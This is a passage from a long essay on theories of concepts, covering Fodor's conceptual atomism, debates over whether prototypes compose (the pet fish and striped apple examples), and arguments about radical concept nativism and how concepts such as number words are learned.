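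Frege would have said that the two concepts have different senses, and that senses are abstract. As Stainton and Viger reconstruct it, Fodor's argument against this is that if a person can grasp one abstract sense in several ways, a difference in sense won't account for every difference in how she thinks about a thing, so what distinguishes concepts with the same reference has to be in the head. Stainton and Viger think Frege could accept the premise. They imagine Juan, a bilingual speaker of English and Spanish, who is quicker to infer that Latin philosophers were gifted when he thinks of the Roman orator as "Cicerón" than when he thinks of him as "Cicero". The two names have the same sense, but their different tone affects his thinking. On this reply, something in Juan's head distinguishes his two ways of thinking, as Fodor wanted, but senses remain abstract.

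Fodor's answer raises a problem for psychology, which explains what people do by what they believe and want. If John admires Hesperus and ignores Phosphorus, only the form of his mental symbols can explain the difference, because the content of his thoughts is the same in both cases. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor replied that such cases are rare and count as exceptions to psychological laws. But this doesn't settle when two people have symbols of the same form. Mental symbols have no public spelling, and if they have the same form when they play the same role in two people's thinking, differences in belief may again prevent people from sharing concepts.

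### How beliefs sustain the link

The law connecting birds with BIRD can't be a basic law of nature, so some mechanism must make it hold. For a few sensations, the mechanism may be purely biological. But no part of the nervous system simply responds to protons, and a physicist thinks PROTON at the right moment because she knows some physics and can interpret her instruments. Fodor accepted that beliefs about protons connect PROTON with protons, but he held that the concept is the same whichever beliefs make the connection. Likewise, a deaf birdwatcher who recognises birds by sight and a blind one who recognises them by song both have BIRD.

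Margolis calls whatever maintains such a connection a sustaining mechanism, and he describes three kinds for concepts of natural kinds such as cats and gold. The first is a theory, which is what a physicist relies on. The second is reliance on other people. Putnam, for example, needed to know little more about elms than their name and whom to ask. The third is knowledge of how members of the kind typically appear. Most people who think about cats have no theory of them and don't need experts. They know the shape, movements and sounds that reliably indicate a cat, which Margolis calls the cat syndrome.

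Knowing the syndrome isn't enough, because a skunk altered to look like a cat also has it. Margolis therefore adds psychological essentialism. An essentialist about cats will think CAT when she sees the altered skunk, but will withdraw the judgement if she learns that the animal lacks a cat's hidden nature. She would not withdraw it for a real cat. Fodor's conditions require this asymmetry, so the experiments on altered animals could support atomism as well as the theory theory.

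It also raises the question of whether atomism really differs from the theory theory. If nobody can have CAT without beliefs of some kind, and if essentialist beliefs explain why CAT applies to cats and not to fakes, those beliefs seem to be part of the concept's content. Keil and Wilson (2000), in *The Concept Concept*, ask why the partial understanding that lets people respond to kinds in the world shouldn't be part of their concepts. An atomist can reply that no particular belief is necessary, and that two people with different beliefs about cats have the same concept as long as both sets of beliefs connect it with cats. This reply preserves the main advantage of Fodor's view, that it explains how people who disagree can share a concept.

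Keil and Wilson also argue that atomists can't easily explain why concepts change together. A young child may think that an uncle is any friendly man of a certain age. When she realises that "uncle" is about kinship, she almost immediately realises the same about "aunt" and "grandmother". If each concept depends only on its own link to the world, it is odd that the links change together. An atomist would have to say that a single theory of kinship sustains them all without being part of any of the concepts, which Keil and Wilson call "at best inelegant". But if several links depend on the same beliefs, one would expect them to change together. The child may also have relied on adults from the start, so that her concept UNCLE was always about uncles and only her beliefs changed. It is harder for the atomist to explain how to tell whether a child has changed her beliefs or acquired a new concept.

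### Concepts of things that don't exist

No unicorn has ever caused anyone to think UNICORN, and Fodor's theory allows two responses to this. The first is that laws connect properties, so it could be a law that unicorns would cause UNICORN if there were any. This doesn't work for VULCAN, the concept of a planet that astronomers once believed in, because Vulcan would have been an individual rather than a property. The second is that UNICORN has parts, such as HORSE and HORN, and only the parts need a connection to the world. This would make UNICORN an exception to the rule that lexical concepts are atoms.

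Putnam used the word "witch" to argue that neither response always works. The word has no definition in terms of things that exist. A witch isn't just a woman with magical powers, since people have credited female saints with such powers, and the powers needn't be evil, since *The Wizard of Oz* has good witches. There may also be no fact about what witches would cause if they existed, because the idea of a magical power may not make sense. Putnam also invented the word "superbillionaire" for someone with at least a hundred billion dollars, and imagined that the few such people hide their wealth and never cause anyone to use the word. That example is less troubling, because SUPERBILLIONAIRE is an obvious candidate for a concept with parts, and whether a mental symbol has parts is a fact about its form, which we could in principle discover without first interpreting it.

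Keil and Wilson describe a biologist who finds a fragment of DNA in amber and infers that it came from an unknown mammal, which he names the "schmoo". People can think about schmoos though nobody could recognise one. An atomist can say that SCHMOO is short for something like THE MAMMAL THIS FRAGMENT CAME FROM. Keil and Wilson ask for a principled reason to give SCHMOO parts but not DOORKNOB. One reason is that the biologist introduced "schmoo" with a description, while most people never received one for "doorknob". But if atomists give a concept parts only because their theory would otherwise fail, their claim that most lexical concepts are atoms becomes hard to test.

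Fodor could reply that he offered only sufficient conditions for meaning, not necessary ones, so UNICORN might get its content in some other way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this ad hoc. An exception for numbers would be easier to justify, because numbers are abstract, whereas unicorns would be ordinary physical things if they existed.

### What atomism leaves to psychology

Atomism doesn't explain how typicality affects ratings and response speed, or how people judge altered animals, and Fodor thought it shouldn't. In his view, these are facts about what people believe and how they use their beliefs, and a theory of the beliefs associated with a concept needn't be a theory of the concept itself. Psychologists could therefore keep nearly all their results and give up only the claim that they had discovered what concepts are.

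Reviewers disagreed about whether this was a strength. Keil and Wilson said that atomism didn't help explain how people combine concepts, generalise from examples or change their minds, which is what researchers most want to understand. They also doubted Fodor's model case, RED. They argued that contact with red things isn't necessary for acquiring RED, because someone who had never seen a red object could acquire it from the glow of a bright light through closed eyelids. This objection is weak, because the law concerns what red things would cause if she met them. Their more persuasive objection is that a creature that could see only red, and had no idea of other colours, might not have our concept RED.

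Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Review of Jerry A. Fodor's Concepts*, were more sympathetic. They suspected that whatever determines a concept's reference has no parts, but they thought prototypes affect sorting, learning, memory and inference too widely for any theory of concepts to leave those effects out. Kwong (2008) argues that those who say no single theory of concepts fits the psychological evidence overlook atomism as an exception. A later critique, *atomism pluralism and conceptual content* (2020), calls atomism "fundamentally a defensive position" because its support comes from the supposed failures of other theories. That is largely fair, and it matches what Fodor said in 2004. The case for atomism therefore weakens whenever a rival theory meets one of his objections. The objection he pressed hardest against prototypes was that they can't combine to form complex thoughts.

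## Whether prototypes can be combined into complex thoughts

Someone who has the concepts PET and FISH can think about pet fish without learning anything further, and a theory of concepts has to explain how. Fodor and Lepore thought prototype theory couldn't do this. In *The red herring and the pet fish* (1996) they defend what they call the Standard Objection:

1. Concepts are compositional, because nothing else could explain why thought is productive.
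2. Prototypes are not compositional.
3. So concepts are not prototypes.

If concepts were prototypes, the first premise would require the prototype of PET FISH to follow from the prototypes of PET and FISH and the way they combine. Knowing from experience what pet fish are usually like wouldn't be enough. Fodor and Lepore make the same argument against the view that concepts are exemplars. Most replies dispute the second premise, but some later ones dispute the first.

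### Pet fish and things that aren't wolves

A typical pet is furry and affectionate, and a typical fish is grey, medium-sized and wild. A typical pet fish is small and brightly coloured and lives in a bowl. A goldfish is therefore a poor example of a pet and of a fish, but an excellent example of a pet fish. Neither the pet prototype nor the fish prototype includes bright colours or bowls, so it is hard to see how combining them could produce these features. Laurence and Margolis note that these descriptions of typical pets and fish are very plausible but don't come from an experiment.

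Other complex concepts seem to have no prototype. Fodor accepted that there may be typical grandmothers, but not that there are typical grandmothers whose grandchildren mostly married dentists. CHAIRS BOUGHT ON A WEDNESDAY is a weaker example, since a prototype theorist can say that people think of an ordinary chair. Negation is harder for prototype theory to explain. NOT A WOLF applies to teacups, prime numbers and Tuesdays, which have no typical features in common. Reversing the weights in the prototype of WOLF wouldn't help, because it would make a dog a worse example of NOT A WOLF than a teacup, even though the concept applies equally to both.

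A person can also lack a prototype that other people have. Readers of the novelist Don DeLillo know that his books are usually funny and have slim plots. Laurence and Margolis point out that someone who has never read one can still have the concept DON DELILLO BOOK. If a shop usually stocks his books, she can infer that it will have the latest one, and she can recognise the book there. This counts against identifying concepts with prototypes, even if prototypes combine well.

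### A striped apple in fuzzy logic

The first attempts to combine prototypes used fuzzy set theory, in which a thing can belong to a set to any degree from 0 to 1. The degree to which something is both A and B is the lower of its two degrees, and the degree to which it is not A is 1 minus the degree to which it is A. If Felix is a cat to degree 0.9 and ferocious to degree 0.8, he is a ferocious cat to degree 0.8.

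In 1981 the psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith showed that these rules give the wrong results. Laurence and Margolis illustrate the problem with an apple that has very clear stripes. Suppose it is striped to degree 0.8 but, because apples rarely have stripes, an apple only to degree 0.3. Then

striped apple = min(0.8, 0.3) = 0.3

The rule implies that this fruit is no better an example of a striped apple than of an apple, when it is obviously a much better one. The rules also give the wrong answer for contradictions. The fruit is an apple to degree 0.3, so it counts as "not an apple" to degree 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and as "an apple that is not an apple" to degree min(0.3, 0.7) = 0.3. The right answer is 0, because nothing can be both.

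Osherson and Smith had relied on their own intuitions, so they then collected ratings. Smith and Osherson (1982), in *Conceptual Combination And Fuzzy Set Theory*, asked three groups of 20 people to rate, on a 10-point scale, how well each of 48 pictures fitted a description. One group was given an adjective such as "brown", another a noun such as "apple", and the third the combination. For combinations like "brown apple", where the adjective counts against the noun, the average ratings were 6.93 for the adjective, 3.54 for the noun and 8.52 for the combination. The minimum rule predicts 3.54 for the combination. Averaging the adjective and noun ratings would give about 5.2, and even taking the higher one would give only 6.93.

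The striped apple is a problem only if we treat typicality as a degree of membership. A striped apple is untypical, but it is fully an apple. If we give it a membership of 1 in apples and 0.8 in striped things, the minimum rule gives a reasonable 0.8. The contradiction is more serious, because it arises whenever anything belongs to a set to a degree between 0 and 1, but the fault could be in the logic rather than in prototypes. Kamp and Partee (1995), in *Prototype theory and compositionality*, argue that many of the difficulties come from fuzzy set theory itself and that most of them disappear without it. Prototype theorists still needed another way to explain why a brown apple is such a good example of a brown apple.

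### How RED changes APPLE

In *Combining Prototypes*, Smith, Osherson and colleagues (1988) proposed the selective modification model, in which an adjective changes one part of the noun's prototype and leaves the rest alone. A prototype has attributes, such as colour, and each attribute has possible values, such as red and green. Each value has a number of "votes", which reflect how often it occurs and how noticeable it is. Each attribute also has a weight that reflects how well it distinguishes the category from others.

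To score an object on an attribute, the model takes the votes that the object and the prototype share, subtracts the votes that only one of them has, and multiplies the result by the attribute's weight. Adding RED to APPLE moves all the colour votes to red and increases the weight of colour. Smith and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers, doubling the weight from 1 to 2. The table shows the scores for a typical red apple, which has 30 votes for red, 20 for round and 30 for smooth.

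| Attribute | Votes in APPLE | Score against APPLE | Votes in RED APPLE | Score against RED APPLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| colour | red 25, green 5 | 1 × (25 − 5 − 5) = 15 | red 30 | 2 × (30 − 0 − 0) = 60 |
| shape | round 15, other 5 | 0.5 × (15 − 5 − 5) = 2.5 | unchanged | 2.5 |
| texture | smooth 25, rough 5 | 0.25 × (25 − 5 − 5) = 3.75 | unchanged | 3.75 |
| **Total** | | **21.25** | | **66.25** |

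The red apple scores higher against RED APPLE than against APPLE, as people's ratings imply it should. The increase is 45 points. A brown apple of the same shape and texture scores −53.75 against APPLE, because none of its colour votes match, and 66.25 against BROWN APPLE, an increase of 120 points. This larger increase agrees with an earlier finding that the difference is greater when the adjective is unlikely for the noun.

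The model also did well with real data. Thirty students listed the properties of 15 fruits and another thirty listed those of 15 vegetables, and Smith and colleagues used the number of mentions as votes. They then predicted how typical each item would be of concepts such as RED FRUIT and LONG VEGETABLE, and compared the predictions with ratings from a third group. The correlations averaged about 0.70 over all ten concepts, and 0.88 for the four vegetable combinations. The model failed for LONG FRUIT and WHITE FRUIT, but hardly any of the fruits were long or white, so there was little variation to predict. The predictions depended partly on the ratings, because Smith and colleagues chose the increase in the adjective's weight that fit the ratings best (8.36 for vegetables and 4.21 for fruit).

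This is good evidence that people can work out some new prototypes from old ones. But Fodor and Lepore objected that the model gets RED APPLE right by relying on the logical form of the phrase, not on the prototype of RED. All the colour votes go to red because a red apple has to be red, whereas the features in a prototype are only typical.

Smith and colleagues acknowledged other limits. A fake apple may have an apple's colour and shape but not its taste or origin, so "fake" changes many attributes at once. "Apartment" describes where a dog lives, but people also use what they know about apartments to infer that an apartment dog is probably small and quiet. The model doesn't cover PET FISH either. Smith and colleagues had never claimed that every complex concept has a prototype, or that a prototype is all there is to a concept.

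### Sports that are also games

Hampton developed a model for combinations of two nouns, such as "a sport that is also a game". Jönsson and Hampton (2007), in *On prototypes as defaults*, describe it in six steps:

1. Put the features of both concepts on one list.
2. Keep as necessary any feature that is necessary for either concept, such as gills for fish.
3. Give every other feature the average of its two weights, counting it as 0 for a concept that lacks it.
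4. Remove features whose average weight is low.
5. Use general knowledge to remove features that conflict and to add any that would make the result more coherent.
6. Add features of remembered examples, if there are any.

Suppose physical exertion has a weight of 8 for sports and 0 for games (both numbers are invented). Its average is 4, so it may well survive step 4, and Hampton did find that people judged sports that are games to require physical exertion. More generally, a feature's importance for each of the two concepts broadly predicted the importance people gave it for the combination. There were also exceptions of the kind step 5 allows for. For example, people did not think that pet birds migrate south for the winter, or that pet fish are warm and cuddly.

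The model also correctly predicts that people's judgements of membership sometimes violate ordinary logic. Anything that is both a sport and a game must be a sport, but a person who compares chess with an averaged prototype might accept it as a sport that is also a game while denying that it is a sport. Hampton found sizeable departures from logic of this kind, which suggests that people use something like a combined prototype to make these judgements. Fodor could answer that people sometimes misjudge what falls under their own complex concepts, as they do when they call 798 odd.

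Steps 5 and 6 can explain the goldfish's bright colours and its bowl, but only by using knowledge that isn't in the prototypes of PET and FISH. Fodor and Lepore concluded that prototypes "work like idioms", such as "kick the bucket", whose meaning nobody can work out from "kick" and "bucket". Fodor later added that the concept PET FISH, unlike its prototype, does not behave like an idiom. A pet fish must be a pet and a fish, whereas a man who kicked the bucket need not have kicked anything. So PET FISH appears to have PET and FISH as parts even though its prototype doesn't follow from theirs.

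### Baby Peruvian ducks

The models imply that, when people know nothing special about a combination, they give it many of the noun's typical features. Connolly, Fodor and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Why stereotypes don't even make good defaults*. Forty participants rated, from 1 to 10, how likely statements such as "Ducks have webbed feet" were to be true. Other participants saw the same statement about quacking ducks, baby ducks or baby Peruvian ducks. The experimenters chose the added words to have no bearing on the feature.

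The ratings still fell when the noun was modified, a drop psychologists call the modifier effect. A reanalysis of the data in Strößner's *Default Inheritance in Modified Statements* (2021) gives averages of 8.38 for the plain noun, 7.72 with a typical modifier such as "quacking", 6.88 with an untypical one such as "baby", and 6.49 with two untypical ones. Connolly and colleagues concluded that people don't carry a noun's typical features over to a phrase, and shouldn't, because each added word makes it riskier to assume that the features still apply. On their view, people first combine the concepts and only then use general knowledge to judge what the thing is like.

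Jönsson and Hampton (2012), in *The modifier effect in within-category induction*, found the same drop but interpreted it differently. Features that people rated more likely for a plain noun also tended to get higher ratings for phrases with untypical modifiers (correlations of 0.41 and 0.42). When 40 other students saw the two statements side by side, they called them equally likely 60% to 69% of the time, depending on the modifier. The most common explanation for preferring the plain statement (45%) was that the longer one was pointlessly specific. Only 14% of the explanations were doubts about whether the feature would carry over.

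These results show that people often do rely on the noun's typical features. Jönsson and Hampton had also argued in 2007 that the prototype models don't rule out a drop in how likely such sentences seem. In the table above, colour, shape and texture have weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 for APPLE, so doubling the weight of colour reduces shape's share of the total from 29% to 18%. But they acknowledged that a further assumption is needed to conclude that this makes "red apples are round" seem less likely, because the weights measure how much a feature contributes to typicality rather than how likely it is.

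People tend to rate "All sofas have backrests" as more likely than "All handmade sofas have backrests", although the first implies the second. This is hard to explain as careful reasoning from general knowledge. Jönsson and Hampton think people judge by resemblance to a prototype. Strößner prefers an explanation based on conversation, in which people expect a speaker who adds "handmade" to have a reason for doing so.

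Even if people rely on typical features, they could do so after combining the concepts. *If Birds Have Sesamoid Bones, Do Blackbirds Have Sesamoid Bones?*, an article on compound words, reports that people are quicker to confirm "peeled apples are white" than "peeled apples are round". This suggests they don't begin with the features of ordinary apples. But Jönsson and Hampton cite a later experiment in which people had to respond very quickly, and the noun's own features became available first.

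Strößner tested whether combined concepts automatically inherit typical features, using modifiers that conflict with one of those features. If combining DIRTY with PAN brought in the typical features of pans, people should find it harder to reject "dirty pans are used for frying" than "dirty pots are used for frying". Without the modifiers, participants accepted 96% of statements about typical features, like the one about pans, and 25% of the others. With the modifiers, they accepted 19% and 15%. In a second experiment, with phrases such as "paper pearls" and "paper marbles", the figures were 17% and 16%. Strößner infers that people assume typical features when they lack better information, not as part of understanding the phrase. This inference is tentative because it rests largely on not finding an effect. It fits the two-stage account that Connolly and colleagues proposed, and Jönsson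 and Hampton agree that their own results are also consistent with that account.

### Weaker demands on composition

Jönsson and Hampton accept that prototypes are not strictly compositional, but argue that they could still explain productivity if the rules for combining them can be applied again to the results. Someone who can combine APARTMENT and DOG can then combine the result with COAT, and so on without limit. They explain systematicity in the same way, arguing that anyone who can combine SPORT and GAME in one order can combine them in the other.

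Rules that combine prototypes by averaging their features could produce endlessly many new prototypes, but they explain only part of what people can think. The example offered of systematicity is an easy one, because sports that are games are the same things as games that are sports. Averaging features would not distinguish John's loving Mary from Mary's loving John. The rules also don't supply a prototype for NOT A WOLF.

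Jesse Prinz weakened the compositionality requirement in a different way in *Furnishing the Mind* (2002). He argued that concepts must be able to combine compositionally but needn't always do so. People who have seen pet fish can use what they remember, while others can work out a prototype from PET and FISH. This seems enough to explain how people understand new combinations of that kind. Fodor and Lepore had already objected to the idea that people fall back on a prototype they work out. Their example was pet fish that live in Armenia and have recently swallowed their owners. Nobody has met such a fish, and they thought nobody had a prototype of one either. Laurence and Margolis are less sure, since a fish that swallows people must be large, which makes a white shark a better example than a goldfish. But their reasoning about size uses more than the prototypes of the words in the phrase.

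Guillermo Del Pinal, another philosopher, accepts that meanings must be compositional but has a different view of what gets combined. He argues that a word's meaning includes both something that determines its extension and typical information, such as how a thing looks and what it is for. The rules of combination can use either. "Fake gun" can therefore mean something that looks like a gun but isn't one, a meaning the selective modification model couldn't produce. His account lets prototypes contribute to complex meanings, but it treats a concept as more than a prototype.

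The claim that prototypes never combine is too strong, given how well Smith and colleagues predicted ratings for red vegetables. But the argument works against the claim that a concept is just its prototype. People can think about things that aren't wolves without having a prototype of them, and whether something is a pet fish depends on whether it is a pet and a fish, not on how much it resembles a goldfish. Prototypes could still be part of concepts, because a concept might also have a core that combines in the strict way. The argument also doesn't favour Fodor's atoms over definitions, because definitions combine just as well.

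## Whether new concepts can be learned

If BIRD were a definition or a prototype, a child could learn it by putting its parts together, but Fodor held that it has no parts. In *The Language of Thought* (1975) and a 1981 paper, he argued that people don't learn such concepts at all. His conclusion that nearly all lexical concepts are innate, even CARBURETTOR, is called radical concept nativism.

Fodor began by separating learning from other ways of acquiring a concept. A blow to the head might conceivably leave someone with a new concept, but she wouldn't have learned it, because the blow gave her no evidence. He thought experience can serve as evidence only if the learner is testing hypotheses. *Radical Concept Nativism* (Laurence and Margolis 2002) illustrates this with a typical laboratory task. A person sees a series of cards, says which are "flurg", and is told each time whether she is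 right. She may first guess that flurg cards are the ones with circles, then find that a red circle isn't flurg, and finally settle on green. To form that last hypothesis she must already have the concept GREEN, so she has learned what "flurg" means without gaining a new concept.

The argument runs as follows:

1. Learning a concept means testing hypotheses about what it applies to.
2. To state the right hypothesis, a person needs either the concept itself or parts that define it.
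3. Lexical concepts have no such parts.
4. So nobody learns a lexical concept.
5. Concepts that nobody learns are innate.
6. So lexical concepts are innate.

In a talk transcribed in Niyogi and Snedeker's *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (2005), Fodor pointed out that Locke and Hume also took it for granted that people don't learn primitive concepts. This didn't trouble them because they thought the primitives were few and came from the senses. Fodor argued that concepts aren't definitions or prototypes, which left him with far more primitives. Laurence and Margolis note that an ordinary adult knows at least 60,000 words, and the innate stock would also have to include concepts for things that nobody has invented yet. The concept CARBURETTOR is included only because no simpler concepts define it.

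On Fodor's 1981 view, experience triggers a concept without giving the person evidence for anything, much as a particular sight can release an instinctive response in an animal. The view therefore doesn't imply that newborn babies think about carburettors. Fodor wrote of his conclusion, "I am not convinced myself."

Putnam objected that evolution could not have prepared the brain for carburettors. His objection is a good reason to doubt Fodor's conclusion, but it doesn't identify the mistake in the argument. Linguists such as Jackendoff accept the reasoning but reject premise 3, because they think word meanings do have parts. Other critics reject premise 1, because people can learn to avoid a food after one bad meal without testing any hypothesis. But nobody acquires CARBURETTOR that way, and Laurence and Margolis show that Fodor could restate his argument without mentioning hypotheses: people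 either build a concept from primitives or have it innately, and they can't build a concept that has no parts. A good reply therefore has to explain how someone could acquire such a concept.

### Bachelors and doorknobs

By 2005 Fodor had decided that he didn't need premise 3, and he made the same case in *LOT 2* (2008). Suppose that BACHELOR does mean *unmarried man*. To learn it, a person must confirm that it applies to unmarried men, so she must be able to think about the property of being an unmarried man. Fodor argued that anyone who can think about that property already has the concept. He applied the same reasoning to GREEN OR TRIANGULAR and concluded that people can't learn complex concepts either.

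This argument is weaker than the original. Even if thinking about a property is enough for having the concept, it doesn't follow that the person had the concept before she framed the hypothesis. The cards in an experiment might lead her to combine GREEN, OR and TRIANGULAR for the first time. In *Learning Matters*, Margolis and Laurence (2011) defend the view that people learn concepts. They suggest that the learning can happen while someone revises an old concept, before the new one exists. Fodor could refuse to call this learning, but the person would still have gained a concept through experience.

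By 2005 Fodor had also given up premise 5. A young bird that imprints on its mother acquires something it neither learned nor had from the start, and people might acquire concepts in a similar way. But this makes it puzzling that people get the concept DOORKNOB from doorknobs, a problem he had raised in 1998. If experience is only a trigger, seeing a swan might just as well give someone the concept SATURN. Hypothesis testing would explain why the concept matches the experience, because doorknobs are evidence about doorknobs, but Fodor had ruled out that explanation.

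Fodor's answer, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, was that to be a doorknob is just to be the kind of thing that minds like ours "lock" to after experience with typical doorknobs. Locking to something means acquiring a symbol with the right lawlike link to it. It is then no mystery that experience with typical doorknobs leads to the concept DOORKNOB, just as it is no mystery that funny jokes amuse people if being funny is just a matter of amusing them. The mind needs an innate mechanism for getting from typical examples to concepts, but DOORKNOB itself doesn't have to be innate. This seems reasonable for doorknobs, but it can't be extended to gold, which would be gold whatever effect it had on our minds.

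In 2008 Fodor divided acquiring a concept into two stages. People first learn what typical examples are like by picking up statistical regularities, which even infants can do. The brain then locks to the property the concept expresses, a stage he thought belonged to neurology and not psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people get PURGATORY from books, stories and sermons, which can convey the concept only to someone who understands them. Fodor could assign this understanding to the first stage, but that stage consists of learning what typical examples are like, and people have no examples of purgatory to learn from.

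### Acquiring a link to cats

Margolis uses Fodor's own theory of content to reject premise 1. On that theory, having the concept CAT means having a symbol with the right link to cats. A person can therefore acquire CAT by acquiring a mechanism that maintains the link, without needing a hypothesis about what the symbol means.

Laurence and Margolis describe how a child might learn a new concept. She sees an unfamiliar animal, perhaps while hearing a new noun, and forms a new mental symbol for it. She stores the animal's shape first, and later the rest of what Margolis calls the cat syndrome. This information and her essentialism together make the symbol respond to cats in the way Fodor's theory requires.

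Young children seem to have the necessary biases. Nancy Soja, Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke showed two-and-a-half-year-olds a T-shaped piece of brass pipe and called it "my blicket". They then offered them a T-shaped piece made of something else and a few fragments of the original material. When asked for the blicket, the children strongly preferred the T-shaped piece. When the first sample was a substance instead of an object, they chose by material. In similar experiments by Barbara Landau and her colleagues, three-year-olds extended a new name to 95% of objects with the same shape, but also to 60% of those with a different shape. These experiments test how children extend words, so they support the account of concepts only indirectly.

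Fodor's later account is similar, since he also thought that people begin by gathering information about typical examples. He would deny only that the last step, when the symbol comes to be about cats, is part of learning. Laurence and Margolis think the whole process counts as learning, because what the child finds out about cats determines what her symbol responds to. On either description, she gains a new concept that has no parts, so CAT need not be innate. Laurence and Margolis acknowledge that their account covers only natural kinds, so CARBURETTOR would need a different mechanism, and that it inherits the problems of Fodor's theory of content.

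### How children learn to count

Carey's reply is aimed at premise 2. Carey (2004) argues that people sometimes create representations more powerful than any they started with, by a process she calls bootstrapping. Her best-known example is the counting words. Young children have one system that keeps track of up to three or four things exactly, and another that represents larger quantities approximately. Neither can represent exactly five. Das, Cheyette and colleagues, in *One is a dot, two is a pair, three is a trend*, set out how a child gets further:

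1. She memorises "one, two, three, four, five" as a string of words. All she knows about "five" is that it comes after "four".
2. Using the system that tracks a few things exactly, she learns what "one" means, then "two", then "three".
3. She notices that moving to the next word goes with adding one thing. This holds from "one" to "two" and again from "two" to "three".
4. She assumes that it holds for the rest of the list. "Five" now means one more than "four", although she can't keep track of five things at once.

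Children usually take the last step at about three and a half, when they suddenly understand all the counting words they can recite. Children who already know what "one", "two" and "three" mean take this step sooner if they get extra practice in counting to three, presumably because the practice helps them notice the match in step 3. Even then, many children who can hand over the right number of objects can't say whether six or nine is more, or whether adding one to seven makes eight or nine.

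On Carey's account, the child first uses "five" as a placeholder, a symbol that has a position in a list but no numerical meaning yet, so she doesn't need to start with the concept FIVE or a definition of it. Georges Rey objected that the meanings of the first few number words fit many rules, including "the next word always means one more" and a rule on which the meanings start again from one after "four". To choose the right rule, the child must be able to represent it. Rey concluded that the child had the means to express FIVE all along, and that learning only made the concept available for use.

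Carey (2014) answers that if such a potential counts as possessing a concept, nobody would deny that babies possess every concept they will ever use, so the claim is empty. This seems right. Rey has shown that the child needs some innate preference for simple rules and some way to represent them, which is much less than an innate concept for each number.

### Learning by finding a program

Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012), in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, built a computer model that learns the counting words by testing hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a short program that takes a set of things and returns a word. The model puts programs together from a small stock of operations. These include tests for whether a set has one, two or three members, a step to the next word in the counting list, and recursion, which allows a program to use itself. The model then ranks the programs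 by Bayes' rule:

P(program | data) ∝ P(data | program) × P(program)

P(program) is higher for simpler programs, and P(data | program) is higher for programs that better predict how speakers use the words. The model received number words at the frequencies found in transcripts of conversations with children. Like children, it learned the first few words one at a time before it found a program for the whole list. Such a program can be very short: if the set has one member, say "one"; otherwise, take a member away, find the word for what is left, and say the next word. Given four biscuits, it removes three one by one, says "one" for the last, then moves forward three words to "four".

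The model is consistent with premises 1 and 2 but not with premise 3, because its number concepts have parts. Fodor would object that the winning program was among the possible combinations from the start, and that the data only made it more probable. Das and colleagues similarly complain that the modellers built in the operations needed for the final answer. In their own model, the learner invents a new type of number when the counting list suggests one. But their model searches 75 candidate systems that already include the one children end up with, so Fodor could make the same objection to it.

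### Making fractions from whole numbers

A simpler example shows what is at stake. Most computer processors have no built-in way to represent a fraction such as a third exactly, but they can add and multiply whole numbers. Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues, in *Why concepts are (probably) vectors*, describe how a programmer can supply fractions anyway, by Church encoding, which means using the operations of one system to reproduce the behaviour of another. The programmer represents the fraction a/b as the pair (a, b) and adds two rules:

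(a, b) + (c, d) = (ad + cb, bd)

(a, b) × (c, d) = (ac, bd)

To add a half and a third, the computer works out (1, 2) + (1, 3) = (1×3 + 1×2, 2×3) = (5, 6), which is five sixths. To multiply them, it works out (1×1, 2×3) = (1, 6), or one sixth. It also needs to treat (1, 2) and (2, 4) as equal, which it can do by checking that 1×4 = 2×2. The pair (1, 2) stands for a half only because of what the rules do with it. No whole number is a half, and nothing about the pair itself makes the 1 a numerator. The same pair could equally be a date. Children who are new to fractions often use the right pairs with the wrong rule, adding the tops and the bottoms to get 2/5 for a half plus a third.

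So a system that starts with whole numbers can come to represent things that none of its primitives represent. Fodor would probably reply that it has gained no expressive power, since a machine that can add, multiply and store pairs could always have expressed fractions. He would also deny that rules alone can make a pair mean *a half*, because he rejected theories on which content comes from conceptual role. This objection is weaker for numbers than for carburettors, since numbers can't cause anyone to think of them.

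Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, accept the point about expressive power but deny that it makes concepts innate. They argue that human minds can in principle carry out any computation, so learning could never add to what they can express. What changes is how much information a person needs from outside in order to form a particular concept. If T(c) is the total information in a concept c, and R(c) is the amount the person still has to get from her surroundings, then

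degree of possession of c = T(c) − R(c)

They illustrate this with word processors. The text of *The Hobbit* contains about 587,000 bits of information. With an ordinary keyboard, the typist has to supply nearly all of it. If the program has a button that inserts the whole book, she supplies almost nothing. If it has 19 unlabelled buttons, one for each chapter, there are 19! possible orders, so she must supply log₂(19!) bits, or about 57. All three programs can produce the same texts, but it would be odd to say the first one already has *The Hobbit* in it. In the same way, someone who knows nothing about engines would have to get nearly all the information for CARBURETTOR from outside.

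Rule and Piantadosi add that learning can extend what a person with a limited memory is able to think. For example, a mind that can combine at most five symbols at once can't form a concept that needs six. But if it first makes two groups of three and gives each group its own symbol, it can form the concept by combining those two symbols. Fodor knew that such limits exist but thought them theoretically uninteresting, though they seem highly relevant to whether actual people learn concepts.

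This is a convincing answer to anyone who calls a concept innate just because a person could construct it. It is less effective against Fodor's theory of content. If CARBURETTOR is about carburettors because of a link to them, the ability to carry out any computation doesn't supply that link. Rule and Piantadosi take no position on what gives concepts their content, so their argument works best with an account like Margolis's.

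### How much is innate

People can learn new concepts even if they are born with many others. In *The Building Blocks of Thought*, Laurence and Margolis (2024) argue against Fodor that people learn concepts, but they also defend a strong form of nativism, which they call rationalism. They hold that many concepts, in many areas of thought, are either innate or acquired through innately specialised learning mechanisms. They give seven arguments that, taken together, are meant to show that this view best explains the evidence.

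Carey gives indigo buntings as an example of animals that learn by a specialised mechanism, one that is good for little else. The birds find their way at night by the stars, and they have to learn where north is by watching the sky. A bunting raised in a planetarium with the wrong stars can be permanently disoriented.

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke has proposed that human infants have six innate systems of core knowledge. Margolis and Laurence (2024), in *Concepts, core knowledge, and the rationalism–empiricism debate*, think six is too few. They argue that children's experience often contains too little information to account for the concepts they acquire, so more of the explanation must lie in what is innate. Experiments in each area are needed to determine how much more, and the answer could differ for number, animals and other people's minds.

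## Whether one kind of structure can do every job

Each of the four main accounts of lexical concepts explains some things well and others badly. The table compares them on seven jobs.

| Job | Definitions | Prototypes | Theories | Fodor's atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick sorting | weak | strong | weak | left to associated beliefs |
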